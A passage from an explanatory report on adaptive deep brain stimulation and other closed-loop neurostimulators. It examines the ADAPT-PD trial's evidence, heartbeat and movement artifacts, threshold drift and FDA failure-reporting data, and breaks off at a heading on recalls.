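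Koeglsperger and colleagues criticize the investigators for basing their claim of equivalence on an endpoint revised after the fact. But the revision made success harder, so it seems unlikely to have been an attempt to rescue a failed trial. Its main drawback is that the percentages are now only descriptive, because no valid planned test supports them.

The size of the margin is a bigger problem, because FDA treats a change of one hour a day as clinically significant, and a patient could lose almost twice that and still count as a success. The percentages also leave out people who had tried a rule and rejected it. When FDA included them, the success rate fell to 79% for the dual-threshold rule and 64% for the single-threshold rule. The lower confidence limit for the single-threshold rule was then 46%, below the trial's goal of 50%.

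### Average gains and individual losses

The table shows the main results for the two rules. The counts of individual patients come from Koeglsperger and colleagues, and the other figures come from the FDA.

| Result, compared with continuous DBS | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Lost less than 2 hours of good "on" time a day | 79% | 91% |
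| The same, including patients who rejected the rule | 64% | 79% |
| Average change in good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Average change in "off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
| Patients who did better / worse | 13 / 16 | 22 / 13 |
| Median change in stimulation energy | −13% | −11% |
| Median change in battery life per year | −4% | +5% |

With the single-threshold rule, more patients got worse than improved, yet the average result improved slightly, so the gains must have been larger, on average, than the losses. With the dual-threshold rule, a larger share of patients improved and the average gain was larger, but about a third still had less good "on" time than before. Nobody knows how to predict which patients will benefit.

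The average gain with the dual-threshold rule is large enough to matter to a patient, but its cause is less clear. Patients knew they were on the new treatment, and clinicians had just spent up to two months tuning it but made no similar effort with continuous DBS during the trial. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that reprogramming continuous DBS typically produces gains of about the same size, although they acknowledge that the data are limited. They also note that starting device-aided treatment often adds three to five hours a day.

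The other measures were inconclusive. Scores on the clinicians' movement examination were slightly better with the dual-threshold rule, by 2.6 points on a 132-point scale. Scores for voice problems, sleep and quality of life barely changed. Participants also wore a sensor on one wrist, which could have been used to check the diaries, but its scores did not correlate with the standard measures. FDA suggests that the sensor may have missed small changes, or symptoms elsewhere in the body.

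The investigators can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Participants were already doing well on continuous DBS, so they had limited room to improve. The trial was designed to show that people could use adaptive DBS safely at home without losing much of their existing benefit, not that it was superior. Bronte-Stewart reported that the dual-threshold gain was statistically significant, with confidence limits of 0.2 and 2.5 hours. In Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025), the engineer Scott Stanslaski called the results "compelling clinical evidence". FDA was more reserved, concluding that the study's limitations ruled out a firm answer on whether adaptive DBS works better than continuous DBS, but that some carefully selected patients may benefit. It approved the feature as an additional programming option.

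There is little blinded evidence in Parkinson's disease. The blinded UCSF trial had only four patients and used gamma rather than beta activity. Medtronic has also completed a randomized, single-blind crossover trial of adaptive against continuous DBS, listed as *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS) Study (Early Adapter) Part II*. However, its stated purpose is to compare how much energy the two modes deliver.

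### Energy and battery life

Saving energy was one of the original arguments for adaptive DBS. For a device that controls current, the energy delivered depends on

current² × pulse frequency × pulse width × electrical resistance.

Energy is proportional to the square of the current, so lowering the amplitude by 10% cuts the energy by 19%. An earlier meta-analysis of 19 small studies found energy savings of about 55%. ADAPT-PD found much smaller savings over 30-day periods of ordinary life at home, and FDA called them not clinically significant.

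Reducing stimulation does not always extend battery life, because the implant also uses power to record and analyse the signal. The single-threshold rule shortened battery life and the dual-threshold rule extended it, partly because the first processes the signal 20 times a second and the second only five. Battery life affects how soon patients without a rechargeable implant need replacement surgery.

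### Harms without a comparison group

The safety figures include the 17 people with directional electrodes. During enrollment and the baseline period, 4 of 85 participants had an adverse event related to stimulation. This rose to 39 of 70 while clinicians were setting up and adjusting adaptive DBS, then fell to 17 of 60 during the evaluation and 17 of 59 over about the next ten months. The most common problems were worsening Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia and tremor. Nearly all the events had resolved by the end of 2023, most after clinicians reprogrammed the device, switched rules or temporarily paused adaptive control.

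These results don't show that adaptive DBS is more than ten times as likely to cause trouble in its first months, because the baseline measured a settled treatment, whereas the setup period involved deliberately changing settings, and the trial counted a complaint that led to reprogramming as an adverse event. But there is no better figure. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that the trial had no group on continuous DBS over the same period and did not adjust event rates for length of exposure.

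The trial recorded 88 falls, in 34 of the 85 participants, and investigators judged 93% of them to be unrelated to the device, stimulation or study procedures. They may well be right, since people with Parkinson's disease often fall. But without a comparison group, the judgement depends on opinions of individual cases by clinicians who knew which treatment the patient was receiving.

The main report found no serious device-related events through long-term follow-up. FDA lists two from the optional extension that followed, a fall and a spinal fracture in one participant, but concludes overall that the trial found no severe adverse event related to adaptive DBS. One participant died during the extension after choking, and reviewers judged the death unrelated to the treatment.

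### Preference and measured benefit

Of the 45 people in the main group who reached the evaluation, 44 chose to continue with adaptive DBS. Medtronic has publicized this result as 98%, but that figure counts only those 45 people. The 44 are about 85% of the 52 who entered the setup phase and 65% of the 68 who enrolled. Going back to continuous DBS also meant leaving the study, so anyone who wanted to stay in it had a reason to keep adaptive DBS.

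Still, many patients liked adaptive DBS. After 30 days on the dual-threshold rule, 28 of 40 preferred it and four preferred their old treatment, continuous DBS. For the single-threshold rule, 22 of 33 preferred it and seven preferred continuous DBS. Of the 38 who answered a satisfaction survey about a year into the trial, 26 were very satisfied and 12 somewhat satisfied. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, an unblinded series in Berlin, reported that six of eight patients chose to stay on adaptive DBS.

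Patients' preferences did not closely match their diary results. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive DBS even though it reduced their good "on" time compared with continuous DBS. Patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had performed worse on this measure as one that had performed better.

Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients may value things the diary doesn't record, such as steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at particular times of day or a greater sense of control. This is plausible, since a person might gladly give up half an hour of good "on" time for a day without sudden changes. But enthusiasm for a new treatment could produce the same pattern. So could measurement error, because a few days of diary entries give only a rough estimate of a month, and some patients whose diaries showed a loss may not have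 had one. An unblinded trial can't separate these explanations.

The mismatch makes it harder to judge a controller by one number. Someone monitoring only "on" time would count some satisfied patients as treatment failures, but could miss a real decline in movement if they relied only on satisfaction instead.

### Epilepsy and chronic pain

*Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy* (Morrell, 2011) reports the pivotal randomized controlled trial of the RNS epilepsy device in 191 people whose seizures had not responded to drugs. All received the implant, but it delivered stimulation in only half of them during a 12-week blinded period. Seizures fell by 37.9% in the stimulated group and 17.3% in the control group.

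Everyone then received stimulation during long-term follow-up. In *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy*, Nair, Laxer and colleagues (2020) found that seizures had fallen by a median of 75% after nine years. The follow-up had no control group, and 162 of the 230 people who entered the long-term study completed it. Physicians could adjust the device and the patients' drugs during the study, so the improvement can't be credited to the controller alone.

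Even the randomized period compared responsive stimulation only with no stimulation. It showed that the treatment worked, but it did not test whether stimulating in response to a seizure-like pattern works better than stimulating on a fixed schedule.

EVOKE, the trial of Saluda's spinal cord stimulator, isolated the effect of closed-loop control. In *Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation to treat chronic back and leg pain (Evoke)*, Mekhail, Levy and colleagues (2020) report randomly assigning 134 people to closed-loop or open-loop stimulation. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who had which. After three months, 82% of the closed-loop group and 60% of the open-loop group had at least halved their pain without increasing their pain medication. The figures at 12 months were 83% and 61%. Because both groups had the same type of device, the difference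 is good evidence that the controller itself helped.

### Rare events, drift and new versions

A trial like EVOKE can show whether a controller helps on average, and even ADAPT-PD could reveal problems that many patients have during setup, but both can miss rare harms. When no one in a group of *n* people has a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 5% for the 60 people who entered ADAPT-PD's evaluation. If a controller fault injured one patient in a hundred each year, the chance of seeing even one case in a year among the 54 people who completed long-term follow-up would be only about 42%.

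ADAPT-PD also left out some of the situations in which a controller is most likely to make errors. It excluded people with artifacts on every available recording channel and people with another implanted stimulator, such as a pacemaker. It also excluded anyone with two separate brain stimulators, because one might sense the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity. According to FDA, the labelling now includes an instruction not to use adaptive DBS in such patients.

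Slow deterioration is equally hard to rule out. After the two 30-day periods, the planned follow-up used quality-of-life questionnaires, a satisfaction survey and reports of adverse events, but not the "on"-time diary. Quality of life stayed roughly level for a year, which is reassuring, but a controller could have become less well matched to a patient's symptoms without the results showing it.

The results also come from two specific locked rules, which adjusted stimulation between limits that were on average less than 1 mA apart. They may not carry over to a different algorithm. Even in ADAPT-PD, where both rules used the same implants and the same kind of brain signal, 15 of the 45 people who reached the evaluation could use only one of the rules.

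## How do these controllers go wrong in patients?

In most published cases, the controller followed its rule but the signal was misleading. Heartbeats, walking and involuntary movements add electrical power to the recording. In other cases, the signal came from the brain but the thresholds didn't fit it, so stimulation stayed at one limit for most of the day. Broken wires and software defects are a different kind of failure, known mostly from reports to regulators.

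### Stimulation driven by the heart

*Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old tennis player with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons put his stimulator in the left side of his chest so that it would not interfere with his right-handed forehand. When the neurologists set up adaptive DBS, his recording showed regular peaks at 89 a minute, the rate of a heartbeat. Under the single-threshold rule, many of these peaks triggered stimulation. Others did not, because the beats came about 0.67 seconds apart and the device briefly ignores the signal after each change.

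Each heartbeat produces a sharp electrical spike, which a Fourier transform spreads across many frequencies, including the beta band the controller uses. The device therefore measures a burst of "beta power" with every beat, even though a pulse of 89 a minute is only about 1.5 cycles per second, far below the beta range.

The heart's electrical signal can swamp the brain's because it is much stronger. *Physiological Artifacts and the Implications for Brain-Machine-Interface Design* (Sorkhabi, Benjaber and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as 0.5 to 5 thousandths of a volt, against 1 to 20 millionths for the local field potential. The implant's amplifier is supposed to remove the heart's signal by recording the difference between two contacts on the electrode, since the heart's voltage reaches both almost equally. However, the signal cancels fully only if the two paths through tissue, wire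 and circuitry match perfectly, which they never do.

Neumann, Sorkhabi and colleagues (2021), in *The sensitivity of ECG contamination to surgical implantation site*, estimate that a chest implant picks up about a thousandth of a volt from the heart, and that the subtraction reduces this by a factor of 100 to 10,000. That leaves 0.1 to 10 millionths of a volt. The brain rhythm used for control in ADAPT-PD averaged about 2 millionths of a volt. The leftover heart signal could therefore be five times as large as the rhythm or too small to matter, depending on how well the paths match.

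How often the heart's electrical signal contaminates a recording depends on where the device is implanted. Neumann and colleagues inspected recordings from 85 patients and found severe contamination in 48.3% of channels from implants on the left side of the body and 15.3% from those on the right. They found none in 32 patients with skull-mounted epilepsy devices, although some of those devices record from the brain's surface, where signals are stronger. Ten of 22 patients with left-sided implants had a usable channel on both sides of the brain, compared with 25 of 28 with right-sided ones. The researchers judged contamination by eye, but their judgement alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

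The way the device delivers current also affects how much the heart's electrical activity contaminates the recording. Current usually flows between the electrode and the implant's metal case, so the case is connected to the recording circuit. In 13 patients, Neumann and colleagues found heart contamination in 17 of 52 channels with the case connected and in only one with it disconnected. A clean recording made in pure sensing mode is therefore poor evidence that the signal will stay clean once the device is ready to stimulate.

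Surgeons now often implant the stimulator on the patient's right side, and *Combining magnetoencephalography with telemetric streaming of intracranial recordings and deep brain stimulation* reports that Medtronic's newer leads are less prone to heartbeat artifacts. The artifacts can still appear late. In a trial described in *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals*, four participants, half of those with the newer leads, had heartbeat artifacts, and in three of them the artifacts first became visible around month 15. Their leads ran through a fluid-filled cavity to a different target, the anterior thalamus, so the timing may not apply to Parkinson's disease. Still, the late onset suggests that one check at setup is not enough.

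### Why raising the arms reveals the fault

Sousa and Tinkhauser propose a quick test for the clinic. The clinician looks for peaks at the patient's heart rate, then asks the patient to raise both arms, which moves the stimulator further from the heart. In the tennis player, the peaks shrank when he raised his arms and grew again when he lowered them. Holding a deep breath also made the peaks smaller and slower, because it reduces the blood returning to the heart and weakens the heart's electrical field.

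The test works best in single-threshold mode, which by default averages the signal over a tenth of a second. Dual-threshold mode averages over 1.2 seconds, which blurs separate beats into a raised level that looks like steady beta power. The fault still occurred in the Swiss patient in dual-threshold mode. When he kept his arms up, measured power slowly fell and the device reduced his stimulation.

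Heart signals can be even harder to spot in long-term recordings, because the implant stores ten-minute averages that don't show individual heartbeats. A clinician checks these averages for a sensible daily pattern, but Sousa and Tinkhauser point out that heart activity and brain rhythms can both fall at night and rise during the day and with exercise. A chart that seems to show the device following the brain could therefore come largely from the heart.

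### Movement that looks like beta power

Movement artifacts are harder to catch because they come and go. In *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients* (van Rheede, Feldmann and colleagues, 2022), four patients performed everyday movements while their implants recorded from both sides of the brain. Measured beta power rose to 196% of its resting level when patients shook their heads, 172% when they nodded, and an average of 140% when they walked. It rose to an average of 427% when they stood up from a chair, but this varied enormously between recordings.

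Most of these movements increased power at 4 to 8 cycles per second even more than in the beta range. A rise across many frequencies at once suggests interference rather than a change in one brain rhythm. The controller can't compare frequencies because it receives only the power in its chosen band. Neumann and colleagues say the physical cause of movement artifacts is still under investigation.

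One patient in the van Rheede study had strong dyskinesia caused by medication, and the patient's home recordings showed extreme daytime peaks. The clinic reading was lower than most of the daytime readings at home and many of the nighttime ones. Thresholds based on that clinic visit would have kept stimulation high for much of the day.

Devices have few defences against this. Koeglsperger and colleagues list the built-in safeguards as amplitude limits, smoothing, and short periods in which the device ignores the signal, and judge them insufficient against movement and outside interference. None of these safeguards checks whether the measured power came from the brain, so the device may not recognise an artifact as a fault and may not switch to its fallback mode.

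The stimulator's own pulses may also create false signals, because they are far larger than anything the brain produces. *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* warns that they can distort sensing and trigger the controller falsely, but found no sign of this at amplitudes up to 3 mA. In *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, interference from stimulation made the signal on one side of a patient's brain unreliable, and the researchers left that side on continuous DBS.

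### Stuck and drifting thresholds in Berlin

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* gives the fullest account of these problems in ordinary care. A team at Berlin's Charité hospital set up Medtronic's dual-threshold rule in eight people who had already been through many programming visits for continuous DBS. Reaching a satisfactory adaptive setting, or giving up, took another 4 to 13 visits, 7.8 on average.

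Finding a signal took some work. In 3 of the 16 brain hemispheres, no beta peak was visible while the patient was on medication. Four patients had sensing on one side only, two because the other side's signal was too noisy and two because the contacts that worked best for treatment could not be used for sensing. The side with sensing can then control stimulation on both sides.

Patients spent two weeks at home on continuous DBS while the implant logged their beta power. The team then set the lower threshold at the 25th percentile of the daytime readings and the upper one at the 75th, which should have made stimulation rise and fall often. At the first follow-up visit, however, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres.

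Stimulation on one man's right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day because his beta power rarely fell below the lower threshold. The team raised his thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. Another man had no home recordings, so the team set his thresholds from a short clinic session. They were too high, and stimulation stayed at the lower limit while he still had symptoms. A stuck controller in effect delivers continuous DBS, but at an amplitude the clinician chose as a limit rather than as an all-day dose.

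In three hemispheres, beta power also drifted up or down over several days, so the thresholds no longer fit the signal and the team had to adjust them repeatedly. The threshold rule can't distinguish such a slow drift from a lasting change in the patient's condition.

Sleep causes a more regular mismatch. Van Rheede and colleagues found that time of day explained 41% of the variation in beta power, mainly because beta power fell at night. In *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one man's stimulation amplitude fell to its lower limit of 2.2 mA overnight, apparently without harm. Low stimulation could be a problem for a patient whose last tablet wears off before dawn. The Berlin team recommends lowering the upper threshold if stimulation doesn't rise again after sleep.

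Patients in Berlin had adverse events from both too little stimulation and too much. Some had worse movement symptoms during the day, longer "off" periods in the morning or painful muscle contractions at night. Others had worse dyskinesia or slurred speech, or found that their symptoms fluctuated faster. The team reports these as reasons for changing settings and does not count each one, so their rates can't be calculated from this series.

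Changing the thresholds did not solve every problem. In four patients, the lower limit on stimulation was too low because clinicians had tested it while levodopa was working. The man whose right side had been stuck also had trouble on his left. Stimulation there adjusted properly between 2.2 and 2.7 mA, but his tremor returned at the bottom of the range, especially before his next dose. Raising the lower limit to 2.4 mA controlled the tremor better and left the controller a range of 0.3 mA.

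After this tuning, seven patients rated themselves on a phone app for about two weeks. Average well-being was 6.7 on a nine-point scale with adaptive DBS, up from 5.9 with continuous DBS, and three of the seven improved significantly. Dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients and better in one. Patients knew which mode they were using and answered only about half the questionnaires during adaptive DBS. The ratings also began after the final adjustment visit, so they leave out the weeks when most of the problems occurred.

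The six patients who stayed on adaptive DBS had been using it for more than four months when the team published its results. One man left before finishing setup because he had only minor complaints and found the extra visits too much trouble. The man with the stuck right side finished setup but went back to continuous DBS because his walking had not improved, although his questionnaire scores had.

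### How the loop can run away

Four of the Berlin patients had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase even though stimulation was following the signal properly. The team suspected that the movement itself might be producing false beta power in such cases. If so, the loop would amplify the dyskinesia instead of correcting it.

In a hypothetical case, the stimulation limits are 2.2 and 2.9 mA, which Cui and colleagues used for their patient, though he took no levodopa. The other numbers are invented. The beta power thresholds are 250 and 500, and the amplitude takes the default 2.5 minutes to cross its range. At 13:00 the patient's levodopa tablet is having its full effect. Real beta power is only 200, so stimulation should stay at its lower limit, but mild dyskinesia adds 320 units of false beta power.

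| Time | Amplitude | Real beta power | False power from movement | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 2.20 mA | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| 13:01 | 2.48 mA | 180 | 430 | 610 |
| 13:02 | 2.76 mA | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| 13:02:30 | 2.90 mA | 150 | 595 | 745 |

Measured power is above 500, so the amplitude rises. The extra stimulation lowers real beta power by 20 units a minute, but it also worsens the dyskinesia, which adds 110 units of false power a minute. Measured power therefore goes up with every increase in stimulation, and the rule raises the amplitude again until it reaches the upper limit. With the faster ramp that Cui and colleagues programmed, 0.05 mA a second, the amplitude would reach that limit in 14 seconds.

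The amplitude is slow to start recovering. If the movement eases until it adds only 200 units, measured power is 350, which lies between the thresholds, so the amplitude stays at 2.9 mA. The amplitude begins to fall only when the movement adds less than 100 units, and then takes another five minutes to return to 2.2 mA.

An upper limit of 2.5 mA would have cut the unwanted increase from 0.7 to 0.3 mA. But the same limit would apply in the evening, when the tablet has worn off and the patient may need the full 2.9 mA. A narrower range restricts how far the controller can change the current, whether the signal is good or bad. Among the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive DBS, the final range averaged only 0.58 mA.

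The Berlin team recorded the first part of this sequence in one woman. During a clinic test, her measured power and stimulation rose while she was walking, then fell after she stopped. The team concluded that artifacts caused most of the rise in power. It inferred the rest of the loop, in which stronger stimulation worsens dyskinesia and the dyskinesia produces more false power.

The team changed her device to use the signal from the side of her brain that was less prone to artifacts, lowered the upper limit, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding to a threshold crossing. The longer wait filters out brief disturbances but would do little against dyskinesia that lasts an hour. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* also recommends testing the upper limit while the patient is on medication, when an unnecessary increase is most likely to cause dyskinesia.

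Better filters could reduce the heart signal that contaminates brain recordings. Neumann and colleagues report that processing a recording afterwards can restore about 80% of the underlying brain activity in many contaminated signals, but an implant would have to do this continuously on a small battery. Mounting the stimulator on the skull would nearly eliminate the heart signal, though Sorkhabi and colleagues note that smaller devices usually have smaller batteries.

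### False and missed detections in epilepsy

The RNS epilepsy device detects abnormal activity far more often than its users have seizures, so nearly all of its detections must be something other than a seizure. *Resting-state background features demonstrate multidien cycles in long-term EEG device recordings* reports an average of one detection every 30 seconds to 3 minutes, or roughly 500 to 2,900 a day.

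Whether a detection without a seizure is an error depends on what the clinician wants the device to do. According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, clinicians first programmed RNS to stop seizures from spreading, but now generally set it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures as well, so that it stimulates frequently. Under that approach, such detections are often intended.

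A missed seizure is more clearly a failure, but it is harder to find. The device keeps only short recordings, typically 90 seconds long, and relies on its own detector to capture the important ones. *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation* acknowledges that clinicians can't rule out missed seizures, because longer recordings require someone to hold a wand against the scalp. The detector's accuracy also varies with its settings. *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization* included only programming periods in which more than 90% of the long detections that researchers reviewed were real seizures. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* describes the search for good settings as largely manual work that takes months or years and may never reach the best balance between false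 alarms and misses.

Unneeded stimulation seems to do little harm in most RNS patients. In *Concurrent brain-responsive and vagus nerve stimulation for treatment of drug-resistant focal epilepsy*, Brown, Sillau and colleagues (2022) studied 64 patients who had both an RNS device and a vagus nerve stimulator, and found a stimulation side effect in one. That patient's electrodes lay over a language area, and stimulation disrupted the ability to understand speech until clinicians changed the current's amplitude and path. Another patient became severely depressed soon after RNS stimulation began, but the clinician could not establish a link, and the depression lifted with both devices running. The study relied on medical records, and doctors tend to ask about the side effects they expect, so it may have missed others.

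### Overstimulation in the spinal cord

An earlier type of spinal cord stimulator adjusted the amplitude when a motion sensor detected a change of posture. It took seconds to respond and could not detect a cough or a laugh, which moves the cord in a fraction of a second. *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations* reports that patients still felt too much stimulation at those moments.

The newer closed-loop devices typically go wrong when measuring the nerve response. The stimulation pulse is much larger than the response that follows it, so the device has to separate the two. *Closed-loop SCS and sensing* (Chakravarthy, Orhurhu and colleagues, 2026), a review that Medtronic sponsored and partly wrote, warns that one common method can overestimate or underestimate the response. An overestimate makes the controller lower a dose that was already right, while an underestimate makes it raise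 the dose, and the patient may feel a jolt.

Published results suggest that the loop helps far more often than it fails. In *Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop*, 25 of 28 patients reported less overstimulation with the loop on than off during a randomized test in the clinic. Chakravarthy and colleagues report that 7 of 54 patients in the same study were using or preferred open-loop stimulation at three months. Four of the seven had no consistent nerve response at a comfortable amplitude, and one had a heart pacemaker that interfered with the loop.

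In the first year, the EVOKE trial recorded 22 non-serious study-related adverse events in its closed-loop group and 9 in its open-loop group. Over two years, the difference in rates was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ranged from slightly fewer events in the closed-loop group to considerably more.

### How much error is acceptable?

Two other clinicians, Müller and Contarino, replied to the Swiss tennis player's case by describing another patient who played tennis. This patient's stimulator was on the right side, where heart artifacts are less likely, but long-term recordings still showed bursts of power that coincided with playing. A beta-driven controller with thresholds in the usual range could have raised stimulation during a match, as if symptoms had returned.

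*Adaptive DBS at Match Point* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) uses the two cases to argue that adaptive DBS needs a defined "error tolerance". Some artifacts, such as those from the heart, can corrupt the signal around the clock, while others cause errors only during certain activities. Sousa and Tinkhauser think stimulation cannot perfectly match symptoms, partly because no brain signal captures everything about a patient's condition. They therefore recommend that clinicians decide how much error is acceptable and make sure patients are safe and comfortable when stimulation briefly and unintentionally stays at its upper or lower limit.

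They compare such a controller to the tennis player Jannik Sinner, who won about 91% of his matches in 2025 but only 56% of the points. A controller that is right only somewhat more often than it is wrong might likewise leave a patient better off overall.

This holds only if a wrong hour costs about as much as a right hour gains. Suppose adaptive DBS is better than continuous DBS by an amount *g* in each hour when it is right, and worse by an amount *l* in each hour when it is wrong. If it is right for a fraction *p* of the time, it comes out ahead when

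*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If gains and losses are equal, the controller needs to be right more than half the time. If a wrong hour does three times as much harm as a right hour does good, the controller needs to be right more than 75% of the time, and Sinner's 56% would be too low. Narrower limits shrink both *g* and *l*. If both shrink in proportion, the required accuracy stays the same, but each mistake does less harm.

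Averages also don't show when errors happen. Movement artifacts occur when a patient is walking, exercising or having dyskinesia, and too much stimulation then could do more harm than it would at rest. A patient might reasonably reject a controller that is right 90% of the time if most of its errors happen when he is crossing a road.

Nobody has measured *p* for adaptive DBS. The closest figure comes from spinal cord stimulation, where Chakravarthy and colleagues report that EVOKE's closed-loop patients were in their target range 95.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for open-loop patients. But that figure depends on the same measured nerve response that guides the controller, so a measurement error could count as a success.

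A patient's improvement doesn't prove that the controller is tracking the disease either. In their first letter, Sousa and Tinkhauser accept that some people may do well on stimulation guided by the heart, which is plausible if their heart activity rises and falls with their need for treatment. Such a patient would have no reason to complain, but a new heart drug or an exercise programme could change the stimulation even if their Parkinson's disease hadn't changed. Koeglsperger and colleagues call for studies of how common artifacts are in daily life and how much they matter. Until those studies exist, clinicians have to set each stimulation limit assuming that the device will sometimes reach it for no medical reason.

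## What do failure reports and recalls reveal, and what do they miss?

Failure reports and recalls often describe broken wires, infections, flat batteries and faulty programming software, but rarely controllers that chose the wrong amplitude. Several recalls involve stimulators that can adjust themselves, but the faults were mostly in communication between the implant and the tablet or phone that programs it. Reports of controller errors are scarce partly because adaptive DBS is new, but probably more because US reporting rules are better suited to devices that break than to devices that correctly apply their control rule to a bad signal.

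### How a report reaches the FDA

Federal medical device reporting rules give a manufacturer 30 calendar days to notify the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

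An injury counts as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent harm. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

Hospitals and outpatient treatment centres have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions. Physicians' offices don't have to report anything, although doctors, patients and families can report voluntarily. Makers therefore depend heavily on clinicians to tell them what happened, as Bennett, MacGuire and colleagues (2021) note in *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices*. An event that no clinician passes on may never reach the FDA.

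The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. An entry names the product and its maker, classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction, and includes standard codes for device and patient problems. It usually also has a short narrative and the maker's account of its own investigation. An entry records a suspicion, so it doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.

The FDA lets makers of some product types combine malfunctions into periodic summaries. It doesn't allow this for the RNS epilepsy device or DBS for Parkinson's symptoms, according to their entries in the FDA's *Product Classification*, so combined reporting can't explain why reports of controller errors are scarce for either type.

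### Why report counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = years of use across all patients × reportable events per year of use × share of events that someone reports.

MAUDE supplies only the number of reports, which depends on how many people use a device, how often it fails and what share of faults reach the FDA. Suppose 10,000 people use device A for a year, 1% have a reportable fault, and half of those faults are reported, giving 50 reports. If 40,000 people use device B with the same fault rate, but only one fault in twenty is reported, there are 20 reports. Device B would look safer, although 400 of its users had a fault, compared with 100 for device A.

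Manufacturers' reporting habits can differ widely. Golovlev and Hillegass (2019), in *New Onset Tinnitus after High-Frequency Spinal Cord Stimulator Implantation*, searched MAUDE for several brands of spinal cord stimulator between September 2015 and September 2018. They found 1,213 reports for one St. Jude model and 903 for Nevro's Senza, but 18 for two Medtronic models and 5 for two from Boston Scientific. They inferred that the companies report differently, but their searches by brand name may also have missed many reports.

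Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. FDA's *TPLC*, a database of reports and recalls by product type, shows 2,259 reports for DBS in its "parkinsonian tremor" category in 2022, 4,388 in 2024 and 3,428 in 2025. The drop in 2025 can't reasonably be attributed to adaptive DBS, which went on sale in the United States that year.

The FDA approved adaptive DBS under "parkinsonian symptoms", but it has classified recalls of the same Percept implants under "parkinsonian tremor" and, in one case, "motor disorders". From July 2024 to June 2026, the symptoms category had 426 reports and the tremor category had 6,472, according to beudamed, a site that compiles FDA data. Anyone who searched only the category used for the approval could miss most reports on Medtronic's implants.

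### What the reports describe

Bennett and colleagues read every report filed in the symptoms category over ten years. Most of the reports concerned Boston Scientific devices, because the other large makers' reports were in the tremor category. After removing duplicates and splitting reports that described two problems, they counted 221 complications. Surgeons removed or revised the device in 40% of them.

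*Complications of deep brain stimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy* (2026) covers 151 reports from January 2018 to March 2024. Practical Neurology's *The Most Prevalent Complications of DBS for Drug-Resistant Epilepsy Reported* (2024), an account of an earlier version, also covers 151 reports but gives July 2013 as the start of the search. Both could be correct if there were no eligible reports before 2018, the year the FDA approved the treatment.

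The table adds FDA's counts for DBS in the tremor category, FDA's *TPLC* counts for spinal cord stimulators, and beudamed's counts for RNS. High impedance means unusually high electrical resistance, often a sign of a damaged wire or loose connection. One report can have several codes.

| Treatment | Period | Sample | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, symptoms category (Bennett and colleagues) | July 2010 to August 2020 | 221 complications | Infection 36, electrode migration 19, device failure 14, bleeding in the brain 14 |
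| DBS, tremor category (FDA) | 2021 to part of 2026 | 17,617 reports | Connection 2,502, high impedance 2,494, damaged material 2,203, battery 2,101 |
| DBS for epilepsy (*Complications of deep brain stimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy*) | January 2018 to March 2024 | 151 reports | Impedance 34, device failure 32, worse seizures 20 |
| RNS for epilepsy (beudamed) | July 2024 to June 2026 | 189 reports | Signal artifact or noise 38, high impedance 29 |
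| Spinal cord stimulation (FDA) | 2020 to part of 2025 | 173,053 reports | Inadequate pain relief 56,953, charging 22,488, high impedance 20,017, battery 19,207 |

The most common problems in failure reports are hardware, infection, power and loss of effect. Software codes are rare. Among reports on spinal cord stimulators, 331 are coded as a computer software problem and 729 as an application program problem.

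RNS stands out because a fifth of its reports are coded as signal artifact or noise. Noise could make the device stimulate needlessly or miss a seizure, but the count doesn't show whether either happened. A damaged lead also produces noise, so some of the 38 reports may describe ordinary hardware failures.

The FDA lists only the fifty most common device problems in each category. For DBS in the tremor category, the fiftieth problem has 45 reports, and signal artifact isn't on the list. About a fifth of the reports on DBS, about a fifth of those on spinal cord stimulation, and 116 of the 189 on RNS have the code "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem". A report of a bad decision by a working controller would most likely get this code.

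### Recalls of devices that can adjust themselves

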